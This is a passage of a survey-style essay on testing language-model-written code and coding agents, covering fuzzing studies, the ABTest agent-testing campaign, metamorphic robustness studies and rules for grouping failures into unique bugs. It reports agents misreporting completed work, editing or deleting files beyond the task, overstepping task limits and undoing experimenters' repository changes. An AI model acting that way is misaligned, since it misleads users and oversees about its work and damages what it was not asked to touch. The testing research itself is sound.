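A tester needs programs with known faults to measure how many faulty programs a fuzzer misses. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) used 96 problems from CSES, a website for practising algorithms. A model wrote twelve solutions to each problem, one for each of twelve prompts, and the site's official tests showed which of the 1,152 programs were wrong.

In SAFuzz, a language model writes a harness that feeds each program inputs within the problem's limits, favouring those likely to strain it. Four oracles then flag programs that take too long, crash, give different outputs for the same input, or show signs of integer overflow, such as a negative total from large positive numbers. None of them compares the program's output with a correct answer.

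The system also tries to avoid wasting time on sound programs. It measures each program's size and complexity, and a language model scores it for eight kinds of risk, such as slow algorithms and missing checks. A classifier trained on half of the programs turns these 14 features into a probability p that the program is faulty. SAFuzz skips programs with a probability below 0.3 and divides the available time T among the others in proportion to p:

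time for program i = T × pᵢ / (sum of p over all programs not skipped)

If SAFuzz has 120 seconds for three programs with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, it gives the first 80 seconds, the second 40 and the third none. It also moves on from a program early if its coverage stops growing.

The other half of the programs served as the test set, with 336 faulty and 240 correct ones:

| Method | Faulty programs found | Recall | Time (minutes) |
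|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time for every program | 245 | 72.9% | 336.5 |
| GreenFuzz, an earlier system that also skips programs | 232 | 69.1% | 242.9 |
| SAFuzz | 226 | 67.3% | 141.3 |
| ChatUniTest, which writes unit tests with a model | 163 | 48.6% | 68.6 |
| SAFuzz and ChatUniTest | 267 | 79.5% | 148.1 |

SAFuzz cut the time by more than half but found 19 fewer faulty programs, which lowered its recall (the share of faulty programs that a method finds). Its reported precision of 85.7 per cent is the share of skipped programs that were correct (198 of 231). Precision usually means the share of alarms that are real. SAFuzz's overall accuracy of 78.9 per cent implies about a dozen false alarms alongside the 226 real ones, which would put its precision in the usual sense at around 95 per cent.

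Even when every program got equal time, fuzzing missed 27 per cent of the faulty ones. Unit tests found some of these because they check for particular answers. The miss rate could well be higher for ordinary code, because half of the prompts asked for a flaw. Several of those flaws, such as slow algorithms and integer overflows, are the kind SAFuzz's oracles detect.

### Fuzzing for wrong output

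Compilers are good for testing wrong output because they can translate a program without reporting an error and still produce one that gives the wrong result. Claude Opus 4.6 and a team at Anthropic built Claude's C Compiler, which cost over $20,000 in model use, according to Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). It can compile the Linux kernel. Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools for testing compilers, examined it with two of them. YARPGen generates C programs and predicts what they should print, and Csmith generates programs for differential testing between compilers.

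In an earlier trial, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr ran YARPGen until it found an error, used another tool to shrink the failing program to a few lines, had OpenAI's Codex repair the compiler, and started again. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from each generator revealed no further errors. All 11 bugs were silent, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed them. Most involved conversions between numbers of different sizes or between signed and unsigned numbers. In C, for example, the negative of an unsigned 8 is normally 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as −8.

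By contrast, Csmith and YARPGen have each found many hundreds of bugs in other compilers. Comparing bug counts would make Claude's compiler look far better than GCC or Clang, but Regehr considers it worse. He describes its bugs as mistakes by someone who had not read the C standard carefully, and does not think his group ever found one like them in GCC. The higher counts come from years of testing, and mostly from complex optimisers, which have many more places where bugs can occur. The share of test programs that a compiler mistranslates better indicates how often it will fail on such programs, and 14 in 101 is very high.

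ProgramBench checks output on a larger scale. Models must recreate 200 programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite, using the documentation and a copy of each original that they can run but not read. An agent created the tests by running the originals on varied inputs and recording what they did, using code coverage to find parts it had not yet tested. This produced 248,853 tests, which the models never saw. In May 2026, none of the nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests for 3 per cent of the programs.

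ProgramBench's results look much worse than those for the ten utilities partly because it sets a different standard. Its models worked without human help for at most six hours per program, and the programs they wrote had to produce the same output as the originals, whereas Shafique and colleagues accepted any behaviour that fitted the manual. ProgramBench also counts failed tests, not unique bugs. A program with the median of 770 tests could fail 38 of them and still score 95 per cent, and all 38 failures might have one cause.

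### From a program's bugs to its author

A tester who treats a program's bugs as evidence about the model that wrote it has to account for everything else that shaped the code, including its libraries. Shafique and colleagues had an agent replace the GNU library in the AI version of `ptx` with RE2, which is designed to avoid such blow-ups. The replacement took about 15 minutes and would probably reduce the AI total from five failures to four, even though the model is the same.

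For judging the model, the number of programs matters more than the number of bugs. Shafique and colleagues describe one AI-written version of each of ten utilities. A second attempt with the same model and instructions might produce different bugs, so the ten utilities provide at most ten observations of how the model performs in this process, however many failures the fuzzers find.

Several bugs may also come from one weakness in the model. In the agents' version of `less`, one audit found a place where the program opened a file without releasing it. The next audit found three more such places, and a later one found a fifth. Each place needed its own repair, so they count as five bugs, but they are weak evidence of five separate weaknesses. The same can happen across programs. Many of the missile programs that Ron and colleagues tested needed separate repairs for the same wrong circle.

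Repeated programs from one model, written under controlled conditions, give more direct evidence about that model. The SAFuzz experiment comes closer to this, with twelve solutions to every problem. Between 27 and 35 per cent of the programs from the six ordinary prompts were faulty, compared with 62.5 to 95 per cent from the six prompts that asked for a flaw. A tester who knew only the combined number of faulty programs could easily blame the model for mistakes that the prompts had requested.

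## What does fuzzing find in the behaviour of coding agents?

A coding agent can fail without leaving a bug in any program, for example by deleting the wrong file, editing code the user wanted left alone, or reporting work it has not done. Tests of the finished code can miss such failures, so a tester has to check what the agent did at each step. *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) checked each step for three terminal agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, using tasks built from failures that users had reported.

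### From bug reports to tasks

In one of these reports, a user asked Gemini CLI to move the files in a folder into a new project directory. The agent said it had already moved them, but a listing showed nine items in the folder, so it tried again. Later it said it had lost the files and advised the user to check the Recycle Bin.

Dai and colleagues collected 400 reports, which users had filed on GitHub between July 2025 and January 2026. They favoured reports that developers had confirmed, and left out problems with the display, billing, logins and the companies' servers. They then broke the reports down into two kinds of building block:

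- An interaction pattern is a workflow, such as attempting an operation, checking the state of the files and repairing any mismatch.
- An action type is the operation under strain, such as moving files or undoing a change.

This gave 47 patterns and 128 action types, which can form 6,016 pairs. A language model filtered these down to 647 pairs in which the action fits into the workflow, the steps make sense together, and a failure would leave visible evidence. Each pair became a template, which a model then turned into one task in Click, an open-source Python library for building command-line programs.

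The first template combines a workflow that leaves files behind with the action of undoing it. Its steps have blanks for the command and the file names. The model filled in the blanks and added the rollback, which produced this task, called Test-0001:

1. Run the tests in `tests/test_types.py`.
2. Generate the files `output/test_report.json` and `output/coverage.xml`.
3. Check that both files exist.
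4. Check that the report contains results.
5. Undo part of the work by deleting the report.
6. Check that `coverage.xml` still exists.

ABTest starts each task in a fresh copy of the repository and gives the agent the steps one at a time in a single session. It records the agent's commands and messages, and every file the agent adds, changes or deletes.

At step 5 of the recorded run, the agent deleted the report as instructed. It then ran the tests again, which recreated the report, and tried to edit an unrelated file, `tests/test_utils.py`. In its last message, the agent reported that the edit had failed because the file did not contain the text to be replaced. The record still lists that file as changed, perhaps because of an earlier edit. Since `coverage.xml` was still in place, the check in step 6 would not have detected a problem.

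After each run, ABTest automatically checks for actions that depart from the instructions and for file changes that the task does not call for. It discards runs that stop early because they provide too little evidence about the agent's behaviour, whereas classic fuzzing counts only crashes and hangs. Two of the researchers then read the records of every flagged run and decided whether the agent had misbehaved.

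### What the campaign found

Dai and colleagues ran the 647 tasks once on each of five configurations, each pairing an agent with a model. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 of the 3,235 runs, and reviewers confirmed 642 of those (40.8 per cent) as failures. This share ranged from 23.1 to 59.9 per cent across configurations, so the number of flagged runs is a poor guide to the number of failures. The reviewers examined only flagged runs, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

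They sorted the confirmed cases by severity:

| Severity | Typical problem | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent oversteps the limits of the task | 134 |
| Expected outcome | The agent does not produce a required file or result | 140 |
| Minor | The agent departs from the workflow in a less serious way | 368 |

In the interaction pattern with the most cases (23), the agent must check a result against stated limits and then output only a pass or a fail. In the next (19 cases), it must extract a result from a log, check the format and save it. These rankings are not adjusted for the number of tasks built from each pattern, so a pattern may rank highly just because the agent had more chances to fail on it. The rankings also cannot cover all 642 cases, because the top ten patterns account for 154 and the other 37 have at most 8 each, which makes 450 at most.

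The most productive action type, also with 19 cases, gives the agent conflicting instructions about its output. The agent cannot fully obey them, so the reviewers had to judge whether it handled the conflict sensibly. The second most productive type, with 17 cases, requires detailed logs that do not expose sensitive values. This is difficult but not contradictory, so a leaked password would be a clear failure.

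Dai and colleagues reran the tasks behind the 134 critical cases to check whether the failures were repeatable, and over 90 per cent of the failures recurred. Most are therefore unlikely to be flukes. But the researchers do not report how many times they reran each task, and a failure that happens half the time would probably recur at least once in several attempts. They did not rerun the tasks behind the other 508 cases.

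Running the tasks cost over $2,100, or about 65 cents per run, although the paper still contains a drafting note for a colleague to confirm the figure. The labour of reviewing 1,573 runs by hand may have cost more.

### What the 642 counts

The total of 642 counts runs, so a task that exposed the same fault in all five configurations would count five times. Dai and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex with two models each. Claude Code's two models shared 9 cases and Codex's two shared 28, so counting each shared case once reduces the total to 605. Merging cases across agents would reduce it further, but Dai and colleagues give no figures for that overlap. Gemini CLI alone failed 175 different tasks, so the 642 cases come from between 175 and 605 distinct tasks.

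Several tasks can also fail for one reason. Suppose an agent tends to add a sentence of explanation when the task asks for only a pass or a fail. It could fail every task built from that pattern, and one change to the agent's standing instructions might fix them all. The total depends on what the tester treats as one failure:

| One failure is | Count |
|---|---|
| A confirmed run | 642 |
| A case, with those shared by an agent's two models merged | 605 |
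| An action type with at least one confirmed case | At most 128 |
| An interaction pattern with at least one confirmed case | At most 47 |

The last two rows group failures by how the tester built the task rather than by what the agent did wrong, so they are not better estimates. Two unrelated mistakes in the same workflow would count as one. The total could rise if the tester counted faults instead of runs. In the rollback task, for example, the agent recreated a file it had just deleted and also tried to edit an unrelated one, which may be two separate faults in one run.

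Dai and colleagues do not group the confirmed cases by cause, so the 642 are failing cases, not unique failures like the 24 that Shafique and colleagues reported.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) groups failures during the search. The goal is to find as many distinct failure modes as possible within a fixed budget, so a hundred failures of one kind count for no more than one well-supported mode. When an agent fails, the system keeps the suspected trigger and changes the rest of the task to see whether the failure recurs. For the rollback task, a tester could have the agent work in several other projects, generating two files and deleting one in each. If the agent kept recreating the deleted file, those runs would support a single failure mode.

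Such a list can require a lot of sorting. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with ABTest's, started with 6,051 closed bug reports about the same three agents. It removed duplicates, obsolete reports and reports that did not describe real bugs, then sorted the remaining 3,864 by root cause. Only 10 per cent came from the model's reasoning or behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. Problems with configuration and with connections to other services caused 37.3 per cent.

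Those proportions may not hold for ABTest, which left out many reports of the second sort, but some of its 642 cases may still come from the ordinary software around the model. If an agent's file-editing tool is faulty, developers can repair it without changing the model, and the repair might remove failures from many tasks. Zhang and colleagues labelled 145 reports "ignored an instruction", but sharing a label does not mean that one repair would fix them all.

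### The limits of learning from past failures

Building tasks from bug reports keeps the campaign close to problems people have met in practice, but it also directs the search towards failures that resemble known ones. ABTest can combine a familiar operation with a new workflow, but it does not target operations missing from its 128 action types. Zhang and colleagues note that users rarely report a model's ordinary mistakes as bugs, so these mistakes are probably underrepresented too.

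Using a single repository and one task per template also makes the cause of a failure uncertain. If an agent fails a rollback task in Click, the cause could be rollback in general, something about Click, or the wording of the task. Testing several tasks from the same template, as Turbulence does with its neighbourhoods, would help to separate these explanations.

The models were also small and are now out of date. They included Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Dai and colleagues chose partly for their low cost. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often current agents fail, although some of the same weaknesses persist. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested 17 coding-agent systems, including some that run GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It saves an agent's work partway through a task, then continues from that point both with and without a change to the task or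 its files. Agents that succeeded without the change often failed with it. Some did not preserve valid work or relied on evidence that the change had made obsolete, and the original tests could miss these failures.

### Changing the repository but not the task

The unchanged continuation in *SWE-Shift* serves as a control, which ABTest lacks. Metamorphic testing also provides a control, because the tester alters an input in a way that should not affect the result, such as swapping two numbers in the even-sum task. For a coding agent, the tester can rename functions or reorder code throughout a repository, then ask for the same bug fix. These changes don't affect the program's behaviour, so the tester can use the original tests to check the fix in both versions.

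Drăgoi (2026) made the mildest changes in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology. Drăgoi renamed about 900 classes, methods and variables per task with names of similar meaning, and in further versions also restructured loops and conditions and reordered methods. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, picked three changes at random from a list of 14. Some were routine, but others added unused code containing words from the bug report.

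*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reworded the bug reports, reordered and rewrote code, and replaced each project's names with other plausible ones, such as `LedgerSuite` for `QuerySet`. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the most extensive changes. It routed imports through chains of extra files, moved constants into separate data files, and added flawed near-copies of the file that needed fixing.

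| Study | Tasks | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Drăgoi | 25 Java tasks | −0.3 to +2.6, none significant |
| Mahmud and colleagues | 54 from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro | Down by up to 6.7, significant in 6 of 16 configurations |
| Chen and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | −6.0 to −14.4 |
| Li and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | −12.0 to −26.6, average −17.0 |

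The studies used different models and tasks, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the kind of change probably explains much of the difference. A near-synonym keeps a name's meaning, whereas a programmer who saw `LedgerSuite` would have to work out that it handles database queries. The changes by Li and colleagues would slow anyone down because they force the reader to open more files. A failure on such a repository may reflect the agent's limited ability more than a lack of robustness.

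Drăgoi's result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. When Codex repeated the same task under the same conditions, its score had a standard deviation of 10.6 points, far more than any difference between the original and altered versions. A patch can also score close to 100 without fixing the bug, as long as it breaks nothing else, because the score is the percentage of the project's tests that pass and most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests.

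Drăgoi also examined 78 runs that scored zero because the code did not compile. The agent had made a syntax error in 32 of them, and in the other 46 it had used the wrong names for new parts of the program, although the task specified the correct ones. These failures were spread evenly across the original and altered versions, so the alterations probably did not cause them. Without the originals for comparison, a tester could easily have blamed the renaming.

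Mahmud and colleagues used a stricter measure, in which every required test must pass. For each task and configuration, they ran the agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 altered versions, 17,280 runs in total. The difference was significant in six of the 16 configurations. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is probably real. The largest drop was for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a simple research agent. Three of the 26 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro accounted for about two-thirds of this drop, so success on those three fell by nearly 40 points on average.

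A small average drop can therefore hide a few severe failures. These are harder to detect than the average drop, because with 20 runs per version a tester can detect only changes of about 25 points or more on a single task. Just 14 of the 432 single-task comparisons were significant, fewer than the roughly 22 expected by chance at a 5 per cent error rate, so a tester could not list the affected tasks with confidence.

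Mahmud and colleagues read the records of 20 runs and found some explanations. Some agents' searches turned up the planted code instead of the real code. In another run, an agent using Kimi K2.5 blamed a failing test on an oddly split piece of text, and submitted an incorrect fix without trying to repair it. An agent using MiniMax M2.5 noticed the changes in the project's history and undid them before finishing its work. That agent was reacting to the experiment, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how it would treat a project that developers had rewritten.

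The models have probably seen the projects in SWE-bench Verified during training, and this familiarity may explain part of their losses on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that new names alone lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models they tested this way, more than any other single change. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. The largest drop in their study, 14.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came from 300 tasks they had selected for the strongest signs of memorisation.

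As a check, they ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 per cent) both with and without the changes, which suggests that the changes do not in themselves make tasks harder. But the model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

GPT-5.4-mini solved about 56 fewer of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified after the changes. The number of unique failures this represents depends on the explanation for the drop. If the model had been relying on familiar names, most of those failures share one cause, even though each involves a different bug.

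## When are two failures of a language model the same bug?

In ordinary software, repairs show which failures come from the same bug, as they did for the nine bugs in `cxxfilt`. A language model has no faulty lines to repair, only weights that all its tasks share. A tester therefore has to choose a rule for grouping failures, and the number of unique failures depends on that rule.

There are six main candidates:

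| Rule | Two failures are the same bug if | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | They occur on the same task | A list of the failing tasks |
| Same template | Both tasks come from one template | A generator that uses templates |
| Same symptom | They look the same from outside, such as two crashes | The oracle's verdicts |
| Same mistake in the code | Both programs contain the same error | A person or a model to compare the programs |
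| Same mechanism | The same process inside the model caused both | Access to the model's internals, or experiments on the suspected cause |
| Same training change | Training that repairs one also repairs the other | The ability to retrain the model, and spare failing cases for testing it |

### One campaign, four totals

Here is a hypothetical campaign. A tester generates 100 variants of a list-slicing task, 20 from each of five templates. Each variant names two indices, p and q, and concerns the items from p to q, including both ends. The model attempts every variant once and fails 30. The tester reads the 30 programs and finds three mistakes:

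| Template | Leaves out the item at q | Selects nothing when p = q | Counts positions from 1 | Failing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the even numbers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Find the largest number | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Count the negative numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Reverse the items | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Delete the items | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 4 | 30 |

Four of the programs crash, because Python's `max` function cannot find the largest number in an empty selection. The other 26 return a wrong answer. The tester could report any of these totals:

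| Rule | Unique failures |
|---|---|
| Same task | 30 |
| Same template | 5 |
| Same mistake in the code | 3 |
| Same symptom | 2 |

Software testers count bugs by counting fixes. Here that method also gives 30, because the 30 programs are separate and each needs its own repair, so it does not settle whether the failures are the same bug.

Even the total of three depends on how closely the tester reads the code. When p and q are both 5, a program with the slice `lst[5:5]` selects nothing, and so does one with a special check that treats equal indices as an empty range. The slice is the same mistake as leaving out the item at q, but the check is a different mistake. The two programs behave identically on every list, so the tester can tell them apart only by reading the code. If all nine programs that select nothing use the slice, the total falls from three to two.

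### Tasks, templates and symptoms

Counting by task works well when a model attempts each task several times. If the model fails the even-sum task in three of ten attempts, the tester records one unique failure instead of three. But the tester counts the same mistake again for every task it affects, so the 17 programs that leave out the item at q become 17 unique failures.

It can also merge different mistakes. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, ran six models once each on 865 tasks from four benchmarks and found 114 tasks that no model solved. They read the programs and the failed tests, and identified four patterns:

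| Pattern | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | A sales forecast does not allow for trends that change direction | 67 |
| Wrong type of problem | A question about nested brackets is treated as the familiar one about balanced brackets | 45 |
| Formatting mistake | The program prints 23 without the quotation marks the tests require | 42 |
| Mishandled edge case | A program that converts files ignores those in subfolders | 29 |

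The last column adds up to 183, not 114, because the six models' programs for a task could show more than one pattern. The patterns are also too broad to count as four bugs, because a model that learned to search subfolders would be no better at other edge cases. Some failures may come from the tasks rather than the models, since Sharifloo and colleagues found ambiguous prompts and excessively strict tests among the hardest tasks.

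Grouping by template works when one weakness explains the failures within a template, such as trouble with equal indices. But in the hypothetical campaign, it merges three mistakes in the even-sum template and counts the most common mistake five times, once per template. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbeLLM* that grouping by the wording of the task also merges failures on the same topic, even if the model went wrong in different ways. They therefore group failures by both the question and a description of the error.

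Symptoms are easy to record but often separate very little. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, gave 315 contest problems to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked for a plan and a proof before the code. The failures were as follows:

| Symptom | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 183 | 80 |
| Code does not compile | 6 | 31 |
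| Crash | 10 | 3 |
| Time limit exceeded | 0 | 1 |

The rule is useful for Claude's 31 compilation errors. Claude made only 9 such errors when the prompt asked for code alone, so most of the 31 probably share a cause. Jha and Jha blame poor formatting in the longer answers, although their limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may also have cut some programs short. The rule is almost useless for GPT-4o, because it puts 92 per cent of the failures in one group.

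The symptom can also depend on the programming language. An undeclared variable stops a C program from compiling, but a Python program will start and then crash when it reaches the variable. Grouping failures by symptom would therefore put the same mistake in two groups.

### The same mistake in the code

A rule based on the code itself comes closer to what a programmer means by a bug. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) is the largest attempt to apply such a rule. It covers 86,726 programs that seven models wrote in C, C++, Java and Rust, of which 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed or raised an error while running. It excludes programs that only gave wrong answers, because they produce no error message to help identify the cause.

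GPT-4.1-mini assigned each program to categories based on its code and error message, with 15 categories for compilation errors and 16 for runtime errors. Some categories correspond to a single recurring mistake. Of the 571 C++ programs by Gemini 2.0 Flash that did not compile, 532 lacked a line that loads a standard library. GPT-oss-120b made this mistake only once. It seems reasonable to count the 532 failures as one bug, since the mistake and the fix are much the same each time.

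Other categories are much less specific. "Incompatible parameter types" covers 5,616 errors in Rust alone. It includes any case where a program supplies one type of data where another is needed, so two errors in this category may have only the label in common.

The classifier also had trouble when the error message contained little information. A segmentation fault, which occurs when a program accesses memory it should not, can have several causes. GPT-4.1-mini tended to attribute these faults to an out-of-bounds array index, in effect grouping them by symptom, and so missed some cases of endless recursion and exhausted memory.

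A failure is most clearly the same bug as a known one when the code matches exactly. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on completing code where developers had previously made mistakes, and found that 44.44 per cent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. A tester can check such a match by comparing text, without interpreting the code.

When the text of two programs differs, the tester can compare their behaviour. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) groups programs that give exactly the same outputs on a set of generated tests. Another tester with the same tests would get the same groups, but the method works for only one task at a time. The same slicing mistake gives a wrong total in one task and deletes the wrong items in another, so the outputs do not match.

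Programs can also behave the same way because the model has misread the task. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that models often settle on one incorrect interpretation of an ambiguous task. Comparing outputs would group the programs based on that interpretation as one bug, which is correct if the tester already knows that they are wrong.

Two models can also write the same wrong code for different reasons, and the code alone doesn't show which reason applies. One model might write `lst[1:8]` because it treats Python slices as including the second index, when they stop before it. Another might handle slices correctly but interpret "to index 8" as excluding index 8. Training on Python would help only the first model.

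### The same mechanism

A rule based on mechanism would count those two misunderstandings as separate bugs. Strictly applied, it requires the tester to trace how the model's internal computations produced each answer, but testers usually infer the cause from the model's behavior.

In *ProbeAgent*, a model reads the record of each failed run and describes the error, the condition that triggered it and the action that would have corrected it. An agent that analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the CSV file has made the same kind of error as one that queries a database but never saves the JSON file. If an agent tries to save the file and the attempt fails, the cause is different, but a rule based on symptoms would merge all three failures because the file is missing in each.

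An explanation can fit a single run and still be wrong, so ProbeAgent tests it on altered versions of the task, called siblings. Of 119 explanations that reached this stage, 94 had at least three siblings:

| Result in the sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| The error recurred in fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| The error never recurred | 48 |

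About half of the explanations therefore received no support. Some may still have been right, because an error that an agent makes in one run out of ten has a 39 per cent chance of not appearing in nine runs (three on each of three siblings). Even so, a plausible explanation of one failure is weak evidence that another failure has the same cause.

*TRUE* (2026), which studies errors in reasoning, tests a suspected cause of failure by adding it to problems that the model solved and removing it from problems that the model failed. For the even-sum task, a tester would make the indices equal in a variant that the model had solved, and unequal in one that it had failed. If the model then fails the first variant and solves the second, the equal indices probably matter.

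This identifies the trigger but not the mechanism, since two unrelated processes inside a model could both fail when the indices are equal. Conversely, one process for comparing numbers could in principle contribute to mistakes in slicing lists, checking dates and sorting names. A strict rule would count all of these as one bug, although a user would hardly recognise them as the same problem.

### Repair by training

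For a language model, the closest equivalent of a software fix is a change in training. If training on some failures also fixes others, those failures may share a cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on image classifiers.

The researchers described each misclassified image by 512 visual features, its correct class and the class the network chose. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 85 to 187 groups for each combination of network and dataset. The researchers treated each group as one fault.

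To check this, they took the ten largest groups for each of two networks. They retrained the network on its original images plus 85 per cent of one group, then tested it on the remaining 15 per cent. The retrained network correctly classified about two-thirds of these test images, all of which it had originally misclassified, and 28 to 30 per cent of the images in the other groups.

Training on a group helped that group most, so the groups are clearly not arbitrary. But an ideal software fix would repair all of its own group and none of the others. Training on one group may have helped others because the faults are related, or because further training corrects some borderline mistakes whatever images are added. Images in a group also look alike and have similar wrong labels, so training on some would help with the rest even if the network had no single underlying fault.

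Training has also repaired failures in language models. Huang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of questions they had failed and questions they had answered correctly. Scores on error-prone questions improved, with gains levelling off after 150 to 200 examples, while scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The experiment did not test groups of failures separately, so it can't show which failures share a cause.

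A deeper problem is that repair by training may not work in both directions. Training on failures with equal indices might also repair failures with ranges that start at 0, while training on ranges that start at 0 leaves the failures with equal indices unrepaired. If the two failures are the same bug, it shouldn't matter which one the tester trains on. The count of bugs also depends on how long the tester trains the model, since enough general training might repair every failure and leave a count of one.

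### Automatic grouping

Sorting thousands of failures from a campaign requires software. In ProbeLLM, a model describes each error, and another model converts the question and the description into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of embeddings and leaves isolated failures ungrouped. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, and short Python tasks.

Huang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.3 per cent when people checked the groups, but the groups are less stable than this suggests. For the five models with published figures, between 32 and 51 per cent of failures did not fit into any group. When the researchers varied the algorithm's settings, pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under only 55 to 82 per cent of the settings, depending on the model.

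The source of the questions also affects the number of groups. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29 per cent and its failures formed five groups. In another, with questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error rate was similar at 32 per cent, but the failures formed ten groups.

ProbeAgent starts with pairs of failures instead. It links two failures if their explanations are very similar, and asks a model to judge the uncertain pairs. This can create long chains. Failure A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, although A and C have little in common. If the tester merges every chain, unrelated failures end up together, so *ProbeAgent* splits any group whose members are not clearly more similar to one another than to outsiders. The number of groups depends heavily on this step:

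| Method, applied to the same 961 failures | Groups |
|---|---|
| Sort into fixed categories, such as "incomplete work" | 8 |
| Merge every chain of linked failures | 23 |
| Split groups that are not distinct enough | 505 |
| Split groups by a stricter standard | 665 |

Merging every chain put 650 of the failures in one group. Under the strictest standard, only 38 of the 665 groups contained more than one failure. The fixed categories were too broad to help much with repairs. The 264 cases of "incomplete work" were spread across 163 of the 505 groups, and included agents that planned without acting and agents that stopped before saving a file.

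The researchers also had people check the group descriptions, using a larger set of failures. Two annotators compared each of 30 failures with the description of its assigned group and with a similar description from another group. They accepted 90.0 per cent of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3 per cent of the alternatives. These results are good, but they measure whether a description fits a failure, not whether the number of groups is right. The alternatives the annotators did not reject may be a sign that some groups should be merged.

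A model that names groups of failures can also make them hard to tell apart by choosing names that are too broad. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of models working in teams, sorted descriptions of failed runs into sixteen themes. It banned words such as "verification" and "communicate" from the theme names because the model could have applied those words to almost any failure.

People and models also disagree about which category a failure belongs to. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured this for reasoning errors in models compressed to save memory, and *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) measured it for agents that use software tools. The table compares their results with those for code. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

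| Source | Who or what assigned the labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | Two experts, for runtime errors | Kappa of about 0.62 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, compared with the experts' final labels | 81 to 91% |
| *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* | Two people | Kappa of 0.906 |
| *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* | Two passes by model judges | 71.3% |
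| *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* | Fixed rules, compared with the majority of three models | 77% |

The 77 per cent figure excludes two categories that the models could not recognise from the information they received, which accounted for 45 of the 150 cases. Agreement also varied widely between categories, which an average does not show. The two passes by model judges agreed on 90.3 per cent of outputs with no failure, but on only 7.7 per cent of cases labelled as unnecessary extra calculation. They never agreed on cases where an early error spread unnoticed through the rest of an answer. A count that includes such categories would change from one pass to the next.

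### Do models have discrete bugs?

One view is that "unique bug" has no fixed meaning for a language model. Unlike in ordinary software, no repair can prove a grouping wrong. Different rules group the failures differently, and training repairs some failures in a group along with others outside it. Similarity is a matter of degree, so the tester has to decide where to divide the groups. That decision alone raised ProbeAgent's total from 505 to 665.

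A tester can do useful work without a fixed definition of "the same bug." Software testers' rule of one bug per fix is also a convention. Aghababaeyan and colleagues call faults in neural networks "elusive" but still consider their groups of failures comparable to faults in software. If a tester states the grouping rule in advance, and other testers would form the same groups from the same failures, the number of groups has a definite meaning under that rule.

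The reply is convincing for many practical purposes. A developer may want to read 20 varied examples instead of 600 similar ones, or to know whether a familiar mistake has returned after an update. Neither requires the groups to match separate faults inside the model. But the reply does not justify counting a model's bugs, and the model in the list-slicing example does not have three bugs in the sense that `cxxfilt` had nine.

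The rule for grouping failures also has to be repeatable. Testers can check this by having two judges sort the same failures independently and reporting their agreement for each category. If the judges often disagree about a category, testers can merge it with another or leave it out of the total. To repeat the count or apply a different rule to the same failures, other testers need the failing cases, the instructions given to any model that sorted them, and the threshold for splitting groups.

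## How many failures has a test campaign missed?

A campaign that finds 12 kinds of failure may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction. Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to fuzzing.

In this analogy, each test is a trapped insect and each kind of failure is a species. Passing tests form another, very common species that the tester can ignore. The tester must already have a rule for assigning failures to species.

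### Common and rare failures

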